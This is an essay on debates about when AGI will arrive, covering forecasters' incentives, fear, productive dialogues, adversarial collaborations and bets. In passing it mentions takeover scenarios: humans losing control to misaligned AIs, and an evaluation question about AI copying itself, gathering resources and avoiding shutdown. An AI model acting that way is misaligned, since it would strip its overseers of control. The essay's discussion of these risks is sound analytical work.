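Taylor's 2019 essay was mainly about motives. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years (by 2029), and she called such forecasts a "scam" in the title. She thought money and social pressure pushed forecasts towards early dates, though she didn't think most people were consciously lying.

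Optimistic founders get more funding. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave the project €1.3 billion. Fear of rivals also brings in money. When Japan started a large AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to win government support, as colleagues later admitted in private. Critics can be shunned. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, his colleagues working on AI at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him.

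One commenter replied that calling unconscious bias a "scam" makes it sound like fraud, and that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. Taylor disagreed that it would be as convincing, but another commenter sketched one. In that sketch, researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed. They worried about the field's credibility and saw distant dates as the properly sceptical, scientific view. On this account, sceptics may be protecting their reputations, as founders may be protecting their companies.

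Taylor's essay also shows how easily people misread each other. She quoted a critical reply to Gary Marcus by Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, as an example of how the field treats its critics. Lipton answered that she had left out context, and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. Taylor apologised and added a note, but maintained that such replies help forecasts of early AGI persist, whatever the person replying believes. Six years later, another participant wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated, regardless of their incentives.

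An incentive to predict early AGI makes a person's prediction weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence against early AGI. Suppose a chief executive would predict early AGI 90% of the time if it were near and 60% of the time if it weren't. His prediction multiplies the odds by 1.5, which should raise a listener's forecast from 20% to 27%. If he would make the same prediction in either case, the forecast should stay at 20%. Listeners who lower it because they dislike his incentives are making a mistake.

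Cotra reports that Anthropic said in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a document, so this claim is harder to dismiss as hype than one made in an interview. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of.

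Sceptics come under suspicion as well. In the April 2025 discussion, the sceptic cited a paper that estimated the chance of AGI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. For one step, it gave only a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour to run, even if somebody had already invented the algorithms. An opponent thought this far too low, since AGI could help make its own software and hardware cheaper. This was a good objection, but the opponent added that the authors seemed to have started with their conclusion and worked backwards. The discussion then turned to whether the authors had committed a known fallacy and whether they had heard of it, and nobody answered the objection about costs.

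### Forecasts as identity

In *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US suspects that people like discussing timelines because it feels like a game and they want to have the "right" answer. Yudkowsky said he had spent years yelling at people to stop trading their timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and that they had since moved on to trading made-up probabilities of doom.

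People whose AGI date signals which camp they belong to should find it hard to change, even when new evidence appears. The best-known forecasters show little sign of this reluctance, and several have moved their dates by years within months. It may be more common among people who never publish a forecast, but nobody has checked.

Yudkowsky made the remark while criticising the title of *AI 2027*. He thought the year would attract some attention at first but damage the authors' credibility when 2027 came, and that more cooperative people would bear part of the harm. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect complaining to have any effect.

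Kokotajlo was surprised, and replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice before the project had a title and would probably have changed the name if Yudkowsky had objected. Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he later looked up the team's internal vote, he found that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027". With hindsight he preferred the title without a year, which had come third. Yudkowsky said his own silence may have been a mistake.

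Others defended the published title. One pointed out that the scenario is almost entirely about when powerful AI will arrive, with only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like. Another thought nobody would criticize the authors for the year if AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that if it wasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

The title probably made the discussion less accurate, since many readers mistook the authors' most likely year for a confident prediction. It could do so again at the start of 2028 if people treat that date as a test of early forecasts. One forum user warned against this, estimating that the test would be senseless for about 80% of the registered predictions.

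Refusing to give a number doesn't prevent the problem. Yudkowsky says he replied to Cotra's forecast for the 2050s with, in effect, "You don't know, I don't know", and conceded when pressed that her dates were too late. A commenter thought this account was too generous to Yudkowsky, who had made a bet about 2030, had once suggested that children might not live to see kindergarten, and had rarely pushed back in public against very early dates. The commenter inferred a median of about 2028 to 2030, and argued that if dangerous AI comes after 2037, this forecast will have done worse than Cotra's. Yudkowsky never stated that median, so he can fairly reject it, but without a stated forecast nobody can score him, and people will go on arguing about what he meant.

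### Fear and life plans

Many people in these debates think AGI could kill them. In the April 2025 thread, the sceptic wondered how believers would react in five years when there was no AGI. An opponent replied that they would be happy to admit the mistake and to still be alive.

The tone became much darker in November 2026, after METR's report. Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as being "scared, sad, and angry" that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all. Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast called METR's report possibly the scariest she had ever read about AI. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone.

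Most of these warnings came with conditions. Mowshowitz added that the companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or progress could hit a bottleneck. Mother Jones noted that even most people who worry about AI takeover think the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months. Someone who hears only the frightening part of a careful forecast comes away with a different forecast from the one its author made, and may pass that error on.

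How people cope depends partly on how much time they spend on the subject. The columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo in a 2025 interview that *AI 2027* had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, until his job and his children distracted him. Kokotajlo, who works on the subject every day, said it still gave him nightmares. A conversation between two people in those positions is likely to go badly if one of them treats the subject as an interesting puzzle.

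Fear can also make a community harder to argue with. A partly sympathetic reader of one combative sceptical post suggested in a comment that people who expect to die in two years can't easily stay calm, and that their anxiety spreads and grows in a close-knit group. The author agreed and wished he had softened the post. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it, and fear could just as easily make people avoid the subject or cling to a comforting date.

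Careers and social standing are also at stake. One Effective Altruism Forum user claimed that ten years earlier, someone who thought global poverty mattered much more than AGI could lead a university group or represent the movement in public, and implied that this was no longer true. Another replied that the view was still reasonable but now needed more defence because experts had changed their forecasts for AGI. People whose jobs or friendships depend on a forecast have a reason to resist changing it and to take criticism of it badly.

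Some evidence suggests that fear doesn't determine the forecasts. Kokotajlo was having nightmares in 2025, but he still postponed his predicted dates that December. If the dates had been based on fear, he should have found them harder to postpone.

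## What makes timeline debates productive

It is better to judge a debate about AGI dates by what it changed than by how friendly it was. A productive debate leaves someone with a different forecast, a clearer definition, or an agreed crux (a question whose answer would change someone's mind).

### The Kokotajlo and Erdil conversation

Patel expected a debate when he recorded Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in November 2026, but the two agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil said in his first answer that the main crux was whether there will be a software-only singularity, in which progress accelerates rapidly on a fixed number of chips. He is much less convinced of this than Kokotajlo or Paul Christiano.

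Kokotajlo began by correcting Patel, who had introduced him as thinking AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. He said his claim is that people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He then explained his reasoning in steps, starting with his view that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He said progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly.

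Splitting the forecast this way shows where the two men differ:

P(explosion before 2029) = P(research automated early enough) × P(explosion, given that)

Suppose Kokotajlo gives early automation a 75% chance. He then needs to give the explosion more than 67% to get above 50% overall. Erdil could accept the same 75% and still get 20% overall by giving the explosion 27%. If that is roughly his position, he should change his forecast mainly in response to evidence about how far software can improve without more chips, and not much in response to news that a company has automated more of its research.

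Kokotajlo gives the explosion a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Erdil gives it 20%. Their odds differ by a factor of four, but both could easily be reasonable. Suppose a contract costs 35 cents and pays $1 if the explosion happens before 2029. Kokotajlo would value it at 50 cents and Erdil at 20 cents, so each would expect to gain 15 cents if Erdil sold it to Kokotajlo.

Whether AGI arrives by 2029 won't show who reasoned better. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better.

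| Outcome | Kokotajlo, at 50% | Erdil, at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| No explosion before 2029 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If the true chance were 35%, both forecasts would have the same expected score. Kokotajlo and Erdil would need to disagree by this much on about 13 to 16 unrelated questions before the results could be expected to favour the better forecaster by 20 to 1.

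They did end with a few predictions for 2027. Erdil's, about video games and laundry, are easy to check. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, which sounds firmer than the "slightly more likely than not" given for automated research. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, people who remember Patel's version will probably judge Kokotajlo's forecast more harshly than it deserves.

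The conversation doesn't seem to have closed the gap, since Patel's written introduction still gives their probabilities as 20% and more than 50%. But the two agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. They still disagreed about a pause, which Erdil thinks is premature. They also found a second crux that agreeing on a date wouldn't resolve: how well AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and whether the niceness of today's models is much evidence of that.

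In the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith says he has grown sceptical that the explosion is the right thing to discuss. On the narrower question of whether to prepare, Kokotajlo and Erdil's agreement supports him.

### Dialogues

Erdil and Kokotajlo had argued before, in a November 2023 dialogue with Ajeya Cotra. Erdil recalled on Epoch AI's podcast that neighbouring forecasts in that group differed by about a factor of three, which put him and Kokotajlo about tenfold apart. A year and a half later, he thought some of his predictions had been too conservative, particularly about mathematics. The dialogue was useful partly because he had made predictions specific enough to turn out wrong.

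*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue between Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, worked in some places and failed in others. They made the most progress when Benson-Tilsen numbered the steps of his argument that AGI needs ideas researchers don't have yet, so that Demski could answer them one at a time.

Demski accepted that AGI needs some ideas, though he expected them to be easier to find, and that computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge by default. But he didn't accept that AGI is therefore a long way off, because the same argument would imply that a bridge is a long way off even when engineers are trying to build one. On whether people already have most of the ideas, he thought the main thing left to discuss was what to infer from a machine he could talk to like a person, which is a much smaller dispute than the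 one they started with.

Demski also called their disagreement about whether near-term AI can reach "the important stuff" a probable "double crux", a question whose answer would change both people's minds. The question is still vague, but he tried to make it testable by asking whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies that language models would fail if Benson-Tilsen was right.

Benson-Tilsen and Demski kept repeating themselves when Benson-Tilsen asked where Demski's confidence came from. Benson-Tilsen wrote "What do you think you see?" more than once. Demski compared this to two people looking at a distant object. One says it's a truck and the other says it's a grain silo. The first then asks the second what he thinks he sees, although the second has already told him. It would help more to ask what colour the object is, or to point out the wheels.

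Benson-Tilsen said he couldn't state Demski's view well enough for it to withstand his own questions. He suggested that Demski make three broad claims, expand one of them by one level of detail, and continue until they hit a crux. More usefully, he asked whether Demski's yearly probability of AGI would fall sharply if it hadn't arrived within five years. Demski said it would, because companies can't keep increasing their investment in computing at the present rate beyond 2030. His answer revealed an assumption that people can check without having an opinion about creativity.

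Debaters can also stay on the subject by choosing a single measurable outcome. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a dialogue in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett focused on when US economic growth would exceed 5%, so their dates were at least for the same event.

Live debates have a worse reputation than written ones. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agrees with Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger from AI, that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. Alexander had challenged him to one anyway, because he wanted to read Pinker's own words back to him and watch him squirm. Written disputes aren't always calm either, since the letter answers Pinker's arguments and then attacks his honour. Live discussion can still be useful. A blogger who watched two well-informed people look for a double crux on timelines said it greatly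 improved his own understanding, though neither made any short-term prediction.

### Numbers and open models

Calling timelines "short" or "long" causes confusion because people differ on how many years those words mean. In one online exchange, someone called 20 years or more "long". Another participant objected that this made 20 years sound like the default, when the most thorough forecast available had a median about 35 years away. The first replied that calling ten years "short" had the same problem in reverse and offered to use numbers instead, and the other agreed at once. They also remembered the forecast's median differently, and one of them looked it up.

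Alexander's *My AI Opinions* is a good model of how to argue productively about timelines. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the first two points gives about 32% by 2029. He separately forecast how long after AGI it would take for AI to actually do half of these jobs, giving a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten.

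Alexander forecasts ability and adoption separately, so a critic who thinks offices will be slow to change can dispute the adoption forecast without disputing the ability forecast. He also says what would change his dates. The most likely cause of an earlier arrival is AI speeding up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A shortage of computing power around 2028 or AI's inability to learn continuously could cause a delay.

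Dated forecasts can still be misread, but anyone can check a headline against them. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, Antena 3 ran a Romanian report, based on an article in The Guardian, under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Kokotajlo had said only that his group's estimates, which were already later than 2027, were now a bit later still.

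Precision also makes a forecast easier to attack. Eli Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth stating even if each one is unlikely. Publishing *AI 2027*'s predictions let the team grade them later, and publishing the code let an outside physicist find faults that led Lifland to change the model.

Answering critics in public can at least clarify a claim. After Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, a reader asked whether he had a real job where he used AI every day. The reader did, and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied by repeating his view that current models learn too poorly to take over office work. The reader's experience therefore contradicted him less directly than it seemed to, and the two could then discuss whether AI research differs from the reader's job.

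### Common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan took at least a year to reach an agreement. They first appeared together in November 2024 on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, a podcast whose hosts wanted to find common ground without forcing it. In June 2025 they argued again on Bankless' *AI Debate*, which presented their views as two clashing visions of the future. In November 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with colleagues from both sides.

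The statement was most useful for making each position conditional on strong AGI. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and both agree that it would not if strong AGI arrived soon. Much of the apparent dispute about the nature of AI was therefore about when, or whether, strong AGI would appear.

They also agreed that:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
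- AI will probably reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, but may go on failing at mundane tasks.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not let AI control critical systems.
- Companies should be more transparent, and governments should become better at tracking what they build.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The 2026 FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores support the prediction about benchmarks. People who disagree about timelines also have practical reasons to support the policies. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 5% chance can support monitoring for the same reason as someone who gives it 50%, since monitoring is a small burden compared with being caught by surprise.

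But the authors chose points they could agree on, and general support for transparency is easy to give. The statement includes no shared probability for strong AGI by a particular year, and no observation that would lead one side to adopt the other's view. It improved the definitions but did not change the forecasts.

### An adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and try to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers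 would change their estimates of the danger by 2100.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups hardly converged, and the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning the answer by 2030 would narrow their 20-point gap by only about one point.

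The study was better at ruling out explanations for the disagreement. The sceptics had engaged with the arguments, and the two groups had fairly similar short-term expectations. The sceptics also expected very capable AI to arrive this century. The groups differed mainly over what would happen after that. Changing the question narrowed the gap more than eight weeks of discussion did. When the question covered a thousand years and used a broader definition of harm, the groups' medians were only ten points apart.

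The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its result may not hold for other people. It also concerns how dangerous AI is rather than when AGI will arrive. The method should suit a dispute about 2029 better, because most of the relevant evidence will arrive within two years and neither side has to forecast the rest of the century. An organiser could ask Kokotajlo and Erdil in advance which results from 2027 would change each of their forecasts, and by how much.

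### Bets

To make a bet, two people have to agree on an event, a deadline and a way to decide who won, and this agreement is often more useful than the money.

| Bet | Stakes | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil (2002): a computer passes a strict Turing test | $10,000 each, for charity | End of 2029 | Open |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017): AI ends the world | Caplan paid $100 in advance and gets $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't | Start of 2030 | Open |
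| Christiano and Yudkowsky (2022): AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad | Credit for the forecast | 2025 | Yudkowsky won |
| Marcus's offer to Musk (2022): AI passes three of five tests | $100,000 | 2029 | Musk never accepted |
| Marcus and Brundage (2024): AI can do eight of ten tasks | $2,000 against $20,000, for charity | End of 2027 | Open |

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules are much stricter than the popular idea of the test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

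Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. That is a good sign for Kurzweil, but a two-hour conversation gives a suspicious judge far more chances to identify the machine.

Elon Musk had not defined the AGI he expected by 2029, so Gary Marcus, working with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, proposed five tests. AI had to pass at least three for Musk to win the proposed bet. The bet was never made, so there are no judges, and the right-hand column is only an interpretation of the evidence so far.

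| AI has to be able to | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Within reach, but nobody has run an agreed test |
| Read a novel and reliably answer such questions, going beyond the literal text | Also within reach; the difficulty is "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen | Not met; Erdil expects only simple chores at human speed in 2027 |
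| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not met; AI writes long programs, but OpenAI's agents still fail at many tasks of a few hours |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Closest to being met, after the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis |

Marcus's tests gave people something definite to argue about, but Musk's side could win by passing only the film, novel and proof tests, without the cooking test. A system could pass those three and still be unable to hold most jobs, so Marcus might lose on his own terms and still reasonably deny that AGI had arrived.

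Four of the five tasks, all except cooking, reappear in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI. The bet lists ten tasks in total. The other six are quickly learning new video games, writing accurate biographies, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and three much harder ones: producing a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery, each with little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do eight, so even if it does the seven easier tasks, it must also do one of the hardest three. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis may not count, because Levent Alpöge steered the work.

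Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000. On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. He may have had other reasons, such as drawing attention to the question or settling on a clear list, so we can't reliably infer his forecast from the odds.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky handled this better by agreeing beforehand how much the result of their bet would mean. The bet came out of a long written argument about how suddenly AI would improve. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, doubling the odds that his general view is the better one. If AI failed, the odds would shift toward Christiano's view by a factor of only about 1.1. AI won gold in July 2025, and both sides already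 knew that this was real evidence but not decisive.

Money is an awkward stake for a bet on AGI. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone can't expect to collect, and someone who expects it to make everyone rich will have little use for the winnings. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil trade the $1 contract described earlier, with all payments made at the start of 2029, and Kokotajlo expects a dollar to be worth a fifth as much after the explosion. He should pay at most 17 cents, although he gives the event a 50% chance. If Erdil expects money to keep its value, he won't sell for less than 20 cents, so they can't agree on a price. If he too expects money to lose four fifths of its value, he would sell for as little as 5 cents. They could then trade at 11 cents, but an observer who took that price for a probability would badly underestimate the chance that each of them gives the event.

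Paying in advance solves most of this. Erdil could give Kokotajlo $65 today, and Kokotajlo would repay $100 at the start of 2029 only if there had been no explosion. No money would change hands after an explosion, so its value then wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo expects to repay $50 on average and Erdil expects to get back $80, so each again expects to gain $15 before interest.

In his bet with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan paid his $100 at the outset. If Yudkowsky could have earned 2% a year above inflation on the money, he breaks even at about a 35% chance that AI ends the world before 2030. The bet doesn't establish that Yudkowsky thought the chance was that high, because the sum is small and he joked that he was hoping to exploit Caplan's record of never losing a bet.

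The sceptic also has to trust the believer to keep enough money to repay her on a date the believer thinks may never come, which is harder when the stakes are large. The believer may also be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere. Taking $65 now and repaying $100 after 25 months amounts to borrowing at 23% a year. If Kokotajlo could get an ordinary loan at 10%, he would owe $79 whatever happened. On his assumptions about money after an explosion, that loan would cost him slightly less than the bet.
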